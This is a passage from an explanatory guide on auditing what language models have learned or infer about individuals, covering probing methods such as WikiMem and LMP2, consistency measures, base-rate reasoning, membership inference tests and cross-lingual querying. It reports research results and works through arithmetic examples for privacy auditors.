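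Larger models did not always do better. The 70-billion-weight LLaMA reached only 18.7% for the lesser-known people, although its z-scores were higher. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, had no successes for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. Staufer questioned it by hand about five of them, adding hints from their Wikipedia pages, and got only generalities. He suspects the developer filtered its training text.

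Some failures may be due to the test itself. It uses Wikidata's labels, which can sound unnatural in a sentence, so a model may choose a false value because it fits the grammar better. The test can also count a good answer as wrong, such as "mathematician" for someone Wikidata lists as a logician.

### All, most or any

These percentages depend heavily on how many wordings have to succeed. Staufer reports that if one is enough, LLaMA 3.1-8B had learned over 80% of the facts about well-known people for every property. The 38.8% comes from what he calls a strict interpretation, which the paper describes in two ways. It first defines the rate as the percentage of wordings for which the true value ranks first, but then says, both there and in its list of limitations, that a fact does not count if even one wording fails. Staufer and Morehouse later gave a third description, in which a majority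 of wordings must succeed.

The average success rate over wordings can differ greatly from the share of facts that pass a threshold. If every fact succeeds in four of 11 wordings, the average rate is 36%, but no fact passes a rule that requires a majority or all 11. When Staufer and Morehouse reran the method on a version of the same model, they counted single wordings and got 47.4% for the well-known people. The 38.8% is therefore probably an average over wordings too. An auditor can avoid the ambiguity by giving the count for each claim, such as "7 of 11".

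A rule that accepts any successful wording also produces more false positives. If the model ranked 101 values at random, the right one would come first about 1% of the time. Over 11 independent wordings, the chance of at least one success is about 10%, so an audit of 50 properties would wrongly count about five facts as learned. A majority rule would almost never do this with random rankings. But real rankings are not random. A model that gives everyone the same default answer will give it in most wordings, and auditors can detect this only by testing a control name.

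Each rule suits a different legal question:

| Rule | Question it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any wording | Can someone extract personal data from the model by reasonably likely means? | Counting a lucky guess as learned data |
| Most wordings | Does the model make this claim consistently enough that the developer should correct it? | Missing a claim that one very common question produces |
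| All wordings | Can the developer dismiss the claim as an accident of phrasing? | Rejecting a settled claim because of one clumsy sentence |

Staufer suggests that the lenient rule may be enough for the GDPR's test of reasonable means. This is right as long as a real person might use the successful wording. A wording found only after hours of experimenting is weaker evidence.

Staufer and Morehouse propose something closer to the middle rule for correction and erasure. They recommend treating consistent outputs about a person as personal data, whether or not they are true, but would not apply the rights to correction and erasure to inconsistent guesses. Developers would then not have to correct or erase every random invention, but the rule could exclude a one-off accusation like the murder story about Holmen. Harmless answers to ten other wordings would not undo the damage, so the auditor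 should report a serious accusation even if it appears in only 1 of 11 answers.

### Adapting the test to chat models

Most commercial chat APIs don't score sentences that the auditor supplies, so WikiMem doesn't work on them directly. Telling the model to repeat "Jane Doe lives in Stuttgart" would not help, because the instruction itself would make the sentence likely. Staufer and Morehouse worked around this limitation in February 2026 with LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), the method behind their 50-property tool.

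LMP2 sends the model a sentence whose last word is cut off, such as "Jane Doe lives in St", and tells it to return only the corrected ending. For each property, it tests the beginnings of n true values and 20 random two-letter fragments in five wordings each, which takes 5(n + 20) requests. A model with no particular association will complete each fragment with whatever fits, for example "Po" with "Poland" or "Portugal". If the association is strong, the model may return "Stuttgart" even for "Po".

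The tool first subtracts what the model gives for the generic subject "Person", and then counts how often each answer appears. It ranks the answers by

0.95 × c(v)/c_max + 0.05 × p(v)

where c(v) is the number of times the model gave the answer, c_max is the count for the most frequent answer, and p(v) is the average corrected probability. Frequency makes up nearly all of the score. The tool keeps the top 20 answers, drops the weaker ones and turns the remaining scores into percentages, which it displays as "association strength". Some APIs return no probabilities at all. For these, each answer counts as one vote, unless the model gave the same answer for "Person", in which case it counts as zero.

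A separate "confidence" figure measures how much the answers agree. It is the larger of the leading answer's share of the total and the distribution's skewness (how lopsided it is), both between 0 and 1. Suppose the model answers "Stuttgart" 60 times, "Berlin" 30 times and "Munich" 15 times, each time with the same probability. Stuttgart's share is 57% and the skewness is 0.54, so the confidence is 0.57.

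The lopsidedness measure can badly overstate confidence. If one answer appears ten times and 19 others appear five times each, the distribution is as lopsided as 20 values can be, so the confidence is 1, even though the leading answer makes up less than 10% of the total. An auditor who uses LMP2 should check the counts as well as the confidence figure.

The fragments cause their own problems. Models often shorten "New York" to "New", which could equally be the start of "New Zealand". Two letters of the true answer can also reveal it, especially when few answers are possible.

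### Do the two methods agree?

To check LMP2 against WikiMem, Staufer and Morehouse ran both on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the 100 well-known people from Staufer's study. They tested 5,478 wordings and counted how many put a true value first.

| Property | WikiMem | LMP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 5.6% | 53.9% |
| Citizenship | 37.2% | 53.1% |
| Languages | 39.4% | 53.9% |
| Place of birth | 77.0% | 41.9% |
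| Occupation | 77.6% | 64.8% |
| All five | 47.4% | 53.5% |

The totals are fairly close, but the two methods' verdicts on individual wordings often differ. WikiMem counted 2,599 wordings as successes and LMP2 counted 2,931, with only 1,598 in common. Their verdicts therefore matched on about 57% of the wordings, while two unrelated methods with these success rates would match on about 50%. This gives little support for treating an LMP2 result as equivalent to a WikiMem result for a particular claim about a particular person.

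The gap is largest for sex or gender. The corrections are a likelier cause than safety training, which Staufer had suggested as the explanation for WikiMem's low figure. That figure was already low in the version of the model without safety training. WikiMem subtracts whatever the model predicts from garbled names, and the model may still be able to predict gender from a garbled first name, whereas LMP2 corrects only for what the model predicts about a generic person. LMP2 also supplies the first two letters of the answer, and few answers other than "female" start with "fe".

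LMP2 was more sensitive to wording for birthplaces and occupations. For the Finnish goalkeeper Jussi Jääskeläinen, the model correctly completed "birthplace is mi" as "Mikkeli". With "birth location is mi", Mikkeli ranked much lower, so that wording counted as a failure. Staufer and Morehouse expected larger models to be less sensitive but had not tested this systematically.

The number of random fragments hardly affected the overall rate. Leaving them out lowered it only from 53.5% to 53.0%, and using 40 raised it to 54.1%. An auditor with a limited budget could use ten fragments and test more wordings instead.

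### Eight models, famous people and invented names

Staufer and Morehouse then used LMP2 to question eight models about 100 public figures for each property and 100 invented people. They made the invented names by combining first names and surnames from different countries, and threw out any for which Google suggested a real person. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3, Cohere's Command A and three small open models.

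The accuracy measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's selected answers that are right) and recall (the share of the true values that it found). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model needs high precision and high recall to score well. Grok-3 had the highest average F1 at 0.54, followed by GPT-5 at 0.47. Qwen3 4B scored 0.19 and Ministral 8B scored 0.16.

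Confidence was generally higher for public figures than for invented people, which suggests that the method picks up associations with particular names. The gap was small for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B and largest for Ministral 8B. Ministral 8B was the least accurate model and also the least likely to settle on one answer about an invented person, with confidence falling almost to zero.

For real people, high confidence often went with wrong answers. These are GPT-4o's averages for the public figures:

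| Property | Confidence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Spouse | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Convictions | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Phone number | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Handedness | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Net worth | 0.85 | 0.01 |

GPT-4o was slightly more confident about net worth, where it was almost always wrong, than about dates of birth, where it was usually right. The defaults "+1" and "ambidextrous" explain some of these errors, and subtracting the answers for a generic "Person" did not remove them.

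Some of the high precision figures also look doubtful. The scoring counts an answer as correct if its embedding is similar enough to that of the true value, so a wrong date or phone number may be marked correct. This could be why Grok-3 scored 0.91 for phone numbers, and why Ministral 8B, the weakest model overall, scored 0.84 for dates of birth. An auditor should compare dates and numbers digit by digit.

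Newer models have replaced all eight. A March 2026 follow-up by Staufer and colleagues repeats the results without adding newer models. The F1 scores are therefore a poor guide to what a current chatbot will get right about public figures, and a worse one for private individuals. The confident errors are still a good reason to run control names on whichever version the auditor is testing.

### Cheaper checks of agreement

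An auditor who cannot make a hundred requests per property can ask a question ten times and see whether the answers agree. Researchers have developed more careful versions of this method to detect invented answers, including SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023), which has the model answer the same prompt several times and checks each sentence of one answer against the others. A sentence that the other answers contradict or fail to support is probably invented.

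Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "a hospital in Stuttgart" and "a Stuttgart clinic" can count as one. It then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers name the same employer, the entropy is 0. If eight name a hospital and two name a bank, it is about 0.50, and if all ten name different employers, it is about 2.30.

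Both methods work with a chat product and, unlike LMP2's one-word completions, suit longer answers. They usually repeat a single prompt, which measures how much the answers vary by chance but not how much they depend on the wording. To test the wording too, the auditor can spread the ten requests over ten wordings. If the answers then disagree, repeating one wording several times will show whether the wording is the cause.

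The main drawback of both methods in an audit is that neither compares the answers with those for an invented name. A model that calls everyone ambidextrous has an entropy of 0 on that question. Ten matching answers also come from the same weights, so they are not independent evidence. If the model learned a false claim from a widely copied article, or attributed a namesake's conviction to the person, every answer may repeat the error. WikiMem has the same limitation, since a false story that appears on enough web pages can rank first in all 11 wordings by a wide margin.

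The auditor has to use the answer sheet and evidence outside the model to judge whether a claim is true. Agreement across wordings helps the auditor estimate how likely other people are to see the claim. If every wording produces the claim that a hospital dismissed Jane Doe, and she never worked there, most people who ask about her job history will probably read the same thing, so she should dispute that claim before the ones that appeared only once.

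## Telling stored facts from inference and guessing

A model can give the same answer to every wording of a question and still be guessing. If it always gives Jane Doe's eye colour as brown, it may have learned this from a page about her, inferred it from her name, or given the colour it gives for most people. She can ask a developer to keep the page out of future training data, but a model trained without it may still guess brown because brown eyes are common.

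### What GPT-4o got right about 303 people

Most tests of what models have learned about people use public figures, but Staufer and Morehouse tried their 50-property tool with 303 ordinary adults in 19 EU countries. They recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant chose three properties, and the tool showed GPT-4o's leading answers for each and asked whether they were right. Participants said the top answer was right 45% of the time overall, and at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 properties.

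| Property | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 101 | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 7 | 88% |
| Sexual orientation | 51 | 84% |
| Native language | 43 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 39 | 72% |
| Hair colour | 31 | 72% |
| Facial hair | 10 | 71% |
| Awards received | 2 | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 19 | 63% |
| Citizenship | 18 | 62% |
| Place of education | 6 | 60% |

This list is less alarming than it looks. Eight people tested whether GPT-4o knew how many people they had killed, and it was right for seven of them, presumably because it answered "0". Only three people tested their awards, and GPT-4o was right for two, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. One more wrong answer would have removed education from the list.

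GPT-4o did much worse on facts that would identify or expose someone. It got dates of birth right roughly 4% of the time and occupations right in 2 of 30 cases, and it never got height, medical conditions or phone numbers right. Across all the properties outside the list, about 19% of its answers were right. The overall figure of 45% therefore depends heavily on what people chose to test. More than a third of them chose sex or gender, which accounted for about a quarter of all the correct answers.

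A model can score low on a fact that is easy to guess. GPT-4o was right about handedness for only 1 person in 17, probably because it tended to answer "ambidextrous". It could have been right about most people by answering "right-handed" every time.

### Name cues and facts seen online

GPT-4o was more accurate for people whose names hinted at their background (50.3%) than for the others (28.4%), which suggests that it inferred many of the answers from names. About half the participants lived in Portugal, Poland or Italy, so the result may differ for people with other kinds of names.

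Accuracy was also higher for facts that people had seen or put online (60.8%) than for other facts (32.2%). Staufer and Morehouse take this as a sign that inference is not the whole explanation. However, the facts people had seen online were often easy to guess. For example, 87% of those who tested their sex or gender had seen it online. If GPT-4o's accuracy for each property had been the same whether or not the fact was online, the study's counts imply that it would still have scored about 54% on the online facts and 39% on the rest. The mix of properties therefore accounts for about half of the gap.

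The other half could come from stored facts, but a fact being online was not enough for GPT-4o to get it right. Of the 30 people who tested their occupation, 25 had seen it online, but GPT-4o got only two occupations right.

### Blue eyes and the missing control

Staufer and Morehouse's main argument against guessing is that GPT-4o was right fairly often when it gave less common answers, such as "blue" for eye colour. Answering "brown" for everyone would have been right only for brown-eyed people. They found the same pattern for hair colour, gender and sexual orientation. They call the analysis exploratory because some answers came up for only one person. They also accept that names could explain part of the pattern, since a model could easily give "blue" more often for Scandinavian names than for Portuguese ones.

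The tool's method may also explain part of it. Some of its requests end with the first two letters of the true answer, as in "Jane Doe has eye color bl", while others end with a random letter pair that always contains a vowel. Blue, brown, green and grey all begin with two consonants, so "bl" appears only when the person's true answer starts with it. A model that knew nothing about these people could complete "bl" as "blue" for the blue-eyed and "br" as "brown" for the brown-eyed, and so appear to tell them apart. The tool's correction for a generic "Person" does little to prevent this, because the tool ranks answers mostly by counting them.

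It is unclear how much the hints helped. The tool gave the same kind of hint for occupations, and GPT-4o still nearly always failed on those, so the hints probably help mostly with properties that have few possible answers, such as eye colour.

The tests in the study's appendix do not settle the question, because they varied only the number of random fragments and always included the fragments of the true answer. Comparing the method with WikiMem, which gives no hints, does not settle it either, because the two methods also correct for names differently.

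An auditor can run the missing control fairly easily. For eye colour, the auditor ends the requests in "bl", "br", "gr" and "ha" for everyone, whatever their true colour, and then sends the same requests with control names from the same country as Jane Doe's. If the model answers "blue" for her and for most of the control names, it is probably using the origin of the name. If it answers "blue" for her but "brown" for nearly all the control names, it may have learned something about her.

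### How much a correct answer proves

A correct answer is good evidence of a stored fact only if the model would rarely answer correctly without having stored it. Suppose there is a 1% chance, before any questions are asked, that the model has stored a given fact about a private person, and that it always answers correctly when it has. Out of 10,000 such facts, it would have stored about 100 and would answer all of those correctly.

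If the fact is the person's sex, the model might guess it correctly from the first name 95% of the time. It would then be right about 9,405 of the 9,900 people whose sex it hasn't stored, as well as the 100 whose sex it has. Only about 1% of its 9,505 correct answers would come from stored facts, so a correct answer is almost no evidence that the model has stored the person's sex. If the fact is a full date of birth, which the model has a 1 in 35,000 chance of guessing, it would guess correctly for an average of only 0.28 of the 9,900. About 99.7% of its correct answers would then come from stored facts.

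In general, if π is the chance beforehand that the fact is stored, and g is the chance of a correct answer when it is not, then

P(stored | correct) = π / (π + (1 − π) × g)

The table applies this with π at 1%. The values of g for eye colour, home city and employer are invented.

| Correct answer | Chance of getting it right without having stored it | Chance that it is stored |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 95% | 1.1% |
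| Eye colour | 50% | 2.0% |
| Home city | 5% | 17% |
| Employer | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| Full date of birth | 1 in 35,000 | 99.7% |

Staufer and Morehouse misprint the 1 in 35,000 as "< 0.00003%"; it is about 0.003%. The 1 in 35,000 figure treats every date over about 96 years as equally likely. If a model guesses only dates that would make the person between 20 and 45, its chance of being right is about 1 in 9,000, and a correct date is still 99% likely to be stored. If a probe gives the day of the month as a hint, the chance of guessing the rest over the full 96 years rises to about 1 in 1,200, and the probability that a correct date is stored falls from 99.7% to 92%.

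By this reasoning, the few dates of birth that GPT-4o got right could be the user study's most important result. About 45 people tested theirs, and guessing should almost never get even one right. Two people marked the top answer as correct. But the tool often cuts dates down to their first part, so these two may have seen only a matching day or year. The study does not report what they saw.

The auditor can estimate g by asking the same question about control names and counting how often the model gives Jane Doe's true answer. If the model never gives that answer for 200 control names, then by the rule of three, g is below about 1.5%. If π is 1%, a correct answer about Jane Doe is then at least 40% likely to be stored, which is much higher than 1% but far from proof.

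π is uncertain and may be much lower than 1% for someone who hardly appears online. If π is 1 in 10,000, even a correct full date of birth is only 78% likely to be stored. An auditor should therefore report g and show the result for several values of π.

The auditor also has to count the wrong answers. If a model gives 100 different dates of birth for Jane Doe, its chance of including the right one by luck is about 1 in 350. Several correct answers may also depend on the same clue. A model that infers from a surname that someone is Polish will probably get both their citizenship and native language right, and these should count as one success.

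Holmen's case shows how easily this calculation can overstate the chance that a model had stored a fact. Suppose the model would give Trondheim as the home town of one in ten invented Norwegians, and three sons to one in twenty. The chance of getting both right by luck would be 1 in 200, which makes it 67% likely that the model had stored them. That figure is too high because the reply contained many other details and ChatGPT had told several different stories that day, so the chance that some two details would match his life by luck was much higher than 1 in 200.

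### Inference from text and context

A model can also infer facts about a person from what they write. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by asking models to work out traits such as location, income and sex from comments by 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first answer was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three was right about 95% of the time. In one example, a user complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", and the model concluded that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make this unusual turn. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so they would probably score higher.

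The same thing can happen in an ordinary chat. If Jane Doe pastes in a cover letter and then asks the chatbot what it knows about her, it may give her approximate age and income without having stored either. Staufer and colleagues note that a writing style, an occupation or a hint of location can be enough for a model to attach traits to someone with a common name. Staufer and Morehouse, whose tool sent only first names and surnames, expect models to produce more personal data when a prompt contains more detail.

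To test for this, the auditor can send the same text twice more, once with the name removed and once with a control name. If the model still gives Jane Doe's age, it inferred the age from the text. If it gives her age only when her own name is present, the answer depends on the name, although the model could still be inferring her age from the name itself.

### Testing whether a page was in the training data

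An auditor cannot fully separate stored facts from good guesses using a model's answers alone, so they also need evidence about its training data. A membership test estimates whether a model trained on a particular text, such as the staff page of Jane Doe's hospital. The simplest version compares the text's negative log-likelihood (NLL) with that of similar texts the model has definitely not seen. If the staff page's NLL is unusually low, the model may have trained on it.

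Early tests of this kind appeared to work well, but Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* that researchers often took the training texts from before a certain date and the unseen texts from after it. A test could then tell the two sets apart by differences in wording or formatting alone. When Maini and colleagues removed such differences in 2024, most tests did no better than guessing. Models usually train on a passage only about once, and the passage often resembles other text, so training on it leaves little trace.

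More recent methods do better on long documents. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) splits each document into pieces and calculates several measures for each piece, including the probability the model assigns to its least predictable words. It combines the measures using documents already known to be in or out of the training data, then compares the result with pieces of documents known to be unseen. The final score gives extra weight to pieces that look very likely to have been in the training data, because an ordinary average would hide them when there are only a few.

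They tested this on scientific papers, some of which a Pythia model had trained on. In pairs of one paper from the training data and one from outside it, their method scored the training paper higher 75.5% of the time. The simple likelihood test did so 53.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen papers, their method identified 15.6% of the training papers and the simple test identified 4.2%.

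Base rates matter here too. If there is a 1% chance beforehand that a model trained on a certain page, a positive result from a test this accurate raises it only to about 14%. If the chance was 50%, because the page was on a popular website for years, the same result raises it to 94%. The papers were much longer than most pages about private people, and the test used about 8,000 tokens of each, so one sentence about Jane Doe would probably give a weaker result.

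Detecting whether a record was used in training is easier when a company has further trained a model on a small, specialised collection. Niu and colleagues trained a model on about 90,000 medical questions and answers, going through the set twice. Their method ranked a training record above an unseen one 97% of the time, and found 53% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. A patient whose clinic has trained its own chatbot on case notes may therefore have a better chance of proving it than someone who suspects that ChatGPT learned from a web page. But the method requires token probabilities, access to the model as it was before the extra training, and records known to have been left out of that training.

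*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need token probabilities. A model predicts a word in a document, first from the preceding text alone and then with passages from similar documents added before that text. The extra passages tend to improve the prediction if the document is new to the model and worsen it if the model has memorised the document. With results added up over 100 documents, the method almost perfectly separated collections that open models had trained on from unseen ones, scoring 0.95 where guessing scores 0.5. However, the unseen collections were newer than the training data, and Lau and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the results, as it did in the early tests.

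Their method did not work well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied to the text instead of continuing it, and the results for Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models were unclear. Lau and colleagues conclude that such tests alone cannot prove that a company used specific data. Even a reliable version would be more useful to a local newspaper with a large archive than to a person with one page.

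Rossi and colleagues avoid having to find comparable unseen texts. They look for random strings that already occur in web pages and computer code, such as shortened links. Anyone can generate more strings of the same kind, and these are extremely unlikely to be in the model's training data. If the model assigns higher probability to a collection's real strings than to the generated ones, it was probably trained on that collection. In tests on Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models, this method identified training collections without false positives.

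A phone number is random enough for a similar test. An auditor who can get the model's probabilities could check whether the model gives Jane Doe's number a higher probability after her name than it gives any of 999 random numbers with the same area code. Hers would rank first by luck only about 1 time in 1,000, and a model cannot infer the last digits of a phone number from a name.

### Searching the training data

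For a few models, an auditor can search the training data directly. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes an answer from one of these models and, within seconds, finds training passages containing the same strings of words. Suppose OLMo describes Jane Doe as a nurse in Stuttgart, and the tool finds her hospital's staff page. This is much stronger evidence than a membership test, although the model may still have learned the fact from another page or guessed it. The tool finds only exact matches, so it would miss a page that gives the same information in other words.

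The auditor should also search the training data for her name, including its other spellings. If the name appears nowhere, the model cannot have learned anything about her from text that names her, however convincing its answers are. A search can also explain a false claim, such as a conviction she never had, by turning up a namesake's trial or an inaccurate article.

ChatGPT's training data is not public, so Holmen can collect only indirect evidence. Anyone can look up a page by its address in the index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. If a page about him is there, OpenAI could have trained on it, but this does not prove that it did. If a fact first appeared online after the model's training data ended, the model must have found it through web search, inferred it or guessed it.

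The developer can do much better by searching its own training data for a name together with a town or an employer. This is more useful than the search for an email address that OpenAI ran for the complainant in Ireland.

### Does the origin matter?

Staufer and Morehouse argue that the model's output is what matters to the people affected and to regulators. In their view, a model that keeps making the same claim about someone presents it to readers as fact, even if no stored record lies behind it. An employer who reads that Jane Doe has a conviction will not ask whether the model learned it, inferred it or made it up.

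Some readers of their work disagreed because they felt that an inference about someone is only probable and discloses nothing, so it is not a privacy issue. Most of the study's participants also seemed fairly relaxed. They considered only 4% of the answers a privacy violation, and 5% when GPT-4o was right. Yet 72% said they would want companies to erase or correct personal data that models generate about them. Neither result is much evidence of how people would react to serious accusations, because most participants had tested harmless properties, and agreeing in a survey that companies should correct mistakes requires nothing of the respondent.

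A false claim about a person does much the same harm whether the model learned it or inferred it, but the remedy differs. If the model learned the claim from an article, the developer can remove the article before training the next model. If it inferred the claim from the person's surname, removing text about that person will hardly help, and everyone with a similar name may have the same problem. The claim's origin also affects who is responsible for it. Staufer and colleagues accept that a model's outputs can show which claims it makes but are not enough to establish accountability for them.

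Staufer and Morehouse propose treating consistent outputs as personal data whether or not they are true, which mostly avoids the question of where the outputs came from. But origin still affects which rights would apply under their proposal. People could ask for an inference to be corrected or erased, within limits, but the right of access would cover only data that they or other sources had provided.

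This is hard to defend, because Jane Doe could demand that the company correct an inference but could not ask it to tell her about the inference. The company could also refuse access to a stored fact by calling it an inference, and she could not prove otherwise from the model's answers. The proposal also needs a control name, because a model can consistently give a default answer such as "+1" that has nothing to do with her.

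It would be fairer to give people access to every claim that a model consistently makes about them but not about control names. If a company wants to treat a claim differently because of its origin, it should have to show that origin, since, unlike Jane Doe, it can search the training data.

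## Asking in other languages and scripts

A model that learned something about Jane Doe from a web page in one language may not repeat it when asked in another. Suppose the only article about her lawsuit with a former employer appeared in German, in a Stuttgart newspaper. An auditor could collect 300 answers in English without finding any mention of the lawsuit, while a neighbour who asks in German might read about it in the first answer.

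### How much carries over

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested models on facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. A model wrote a question about each article, and 384 questions remained after people checked them and their translations into the other 11 languages. A typical question would be who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who had an article only in the German Wikipedia.

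When Gemini 2.0 Pro answered a question correctly in its original language, it also got it right in another language 65% of the time. The figure was 100% from German to Indonesian and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese, though each is based on fewer than 30 questions. Facts generally carried over better between languages with the same script.

In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, the same questions ten times in each language. They estimated what share of a model's correct answers in the original language carried over to the others. The average was about 79% between languages with the same script and 62% between languages with different scripts. At those rates, a fact a model gives in eight of ten German answers would appear in about six of ten English answers and five of ten Japanese ones.

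Script made little difference to maths problems and general academic questions, so the difficulty seems to lie in recalling particular facts and names, which is most of what an audit tests. Newer models did clearly better than older ones on those two kinds of question, but not on ECLeKTic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered 25.4% of the translated questions correctly and the smaller gpt-oss-20b 18.0%, but only because the larger model knew more in the original languages; both carried over about the same share of what they knew.

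Bajpai and colleagues consider recall without web search less important in practice because search is easily available. When Goldman and colleagues put the original article into the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 94% of questions correctly in both languages. A chatbot that finds the Stuttgart article could therefore describe the lawsuit in any language. But the chatbot may not search, and a search in English may not find a German article. The auditor should repeat questions about serious claims in each language with search on.

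### Missing facts and less certain answers

A model that answers wrongly in a second language may still be able to retrieve the fact. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that answers in the second language usually centre on the same value as in the first but vary more. They collected ten answers per question in each language from five models, including GPT-5, and compared the averages. For about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, the averages differed between languages no more than correct answers did.

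In their account, asking in a foreign language flattens the probabilities of the model's answers, much as a higher temperature does. Suppose a model is asked in German where Jane Doe lives, and it gives Stuttgart 60%, Berlin 30% and Munich 10%. In English it might give them 47%, 33% and 19%. One German answer and one English answer would then match only 40% of the time, although Stuttgart is the most likely answer in both languages. But two German answers would match only 46% of the time, so a mismatch between single answers is very little evidence of a difference between the languages.

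Setting the temperature to 0 can make a model give the same wrong answer every time. At that setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash always answered that Kreeda Bharti, an organisation with an article only in the Hindi Wikipedia, was founded in 1986. The correct year is 1992. At the default temperature, the model's answers varied but averaged 1991.7. It is better to ask about ten times in each language and compare the most common answers.

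This explanation may not hold for private people. Every fact in the test came from an article with at least 100 views in a year. A model may never have connected a schoolteacher's name in one script with the same name in another. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that answers differ between languages more often when the information is rarer, and that they vary more from run to run in languages with less training text.

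Asking in another language can still reveal more than repeating a question. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, had models translate a question into another language, answer it there and translate the answer back. With one try in each of 13 languages, at least one answer was right 87% of the time, compared with 76% for 13 tries in the original language. A majority vote over the 13 languages was right only about 72% of the time. An auditor should therefore not discard an answer because it appears in only one language, since a story from a local newspaper may well appear in only one.

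Each language also needs its own session. When Diskind and colleagues had a model work through several languages in one reply, it kept its first answer 99% of the time.

### Measuring agreement between languages

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, introduced a measure called RankC that researchers still use. They gave models unfinished statements such as "Steve Jobs worked for" in 17 languages, with about ten possible answers each, and compared how the model ranked those answers in each pair of languages. For one statement, the score is

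Σ wⱼ × P@j

where P@j is the share of the top j answers that the two languages have in common. The weight wⱼ is proportional to e^−j, so with ten answers, first place counts for about 63% of the score. RankC is the average over all statements. It rewards agreement whether or not the answers are true.

BLOOM-3b, an open model with 3 billion weights, averaged only 25%, not much better than the 16% or so that two random rankings of ten answers would score. Models have improved a lot since then, but *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which tested 30 models in six languages, still found noticeable differences between languages in several models with over 20 billion weights.

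RankC needs the model's probabilities for a fixed list of answers. With a chat product, an auditor can use something simpler:

agreement = properties with the same most common answer / properties answered in both languages

Suppose Jane Doe is a German nurse who lives in Stuttgart and once worked in Almaty, Kazakhstan, where many people speak Russian. The auditor asks about six properties ten times in each of three languages. The table uses invented results to show the most common answer and how often it appeared.

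| Property | German | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home city | Stuttgart (9) | Stuttgart (6) | Berlin (4) |
| Occupation | Nurse (8) | Nurse (7) | Nurse (5) |
| Employer | A hospital (7) | A hospital (5) | No answer (8) |
| Native language | German (10) | English (8) | English (9) |
| Lawsuits | Sued her employer (6) | None (9) | None (10) |
| Convictions | None (10) | None (10) | None (10) |

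The model's German and English answers agree on four of six properties, or 67%. The model gave no employer in Russian, so the comparisons with Russian cover only five properties. German and Russian agree on two of these, or 40%, and English and Russian agree on four, or 80%. Although 80% is the highest figure in the table, the model gets her native language wrong and misses the lawsuit in both English and Russian. High agreement can simply mean that the model gives the same default answers in both languages, so the auditor should make the same table for a control name.

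The auditor also needs to know how consistent the model's answers are within one language. Asking the German questions another ten times and comparing the two sets of answers gives a ceiling for the agreement to expect between languages. If the two German sets agree on only 70% of properties, 67% agreement between German and English is not unusual.

Looking only at the most common answer can miss a near tie. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) describes a finer method that collects 20 answers per question in each language, converts them into English and compares how often each value appears. This is worth doing for serious claims.

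### Names in other scripts

Whether a model connects two names for the same person can depend on the script they are written in. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, asked models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of 601 true pairs with the names in Latin letters, but only 8.5% with the names in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. Its internal scores still usually ranked true pairs above false ones, so a model's answer that two names belong to different people is weak evidence that it has not connected them. The models tested were fairly small, with 2 to 24 billion weights.

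The spelling has to be one that people use. Software that converted the Devanagari names into Latin letters produced the usual spelling for at most 4.5% of them, and using its spellings did not reliably improve the answers. Converting from Latin letters raises the same problem. Holmen's middle name, Hjalmar, can appear in Russian as "Yalmar" or, closer to the letters, "Khyalmar", and a model's training data may contain only one of these.

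Many languages also change the ending of a name according to its role in the sentence. In Russian, "about Holmen" is "o Kholmene". *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) lists a Russian version of "Tell me about" that ends in this "o", so a program that inserts the basic form of a man's surname may produce an ungrammatical sentence. "Who is" avoids this problem, but its Russian form differs for men and women, so it reveals the person's sex. A native speaker can usually find a neutral wording.

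Hungarian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean put the family name first, while English texts often reverse the order, so an auditor should ask about both "Kovács Anna" and "Anna Kovács".

Matching names in the answers is no easier. *Multilingual person name recognition and transliteration* describes an older program that matched 25 of 30 Arabic names to the right person. It mistook John McCain, whose name it read as "Jon Mak Kin", for someone called Jean Makoun. Newer software should do better, but even a perfect spelling match can't distinguish people with the same name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) points out that transliteration can show that two spellings could be the same name, but not that they refer to the same person.

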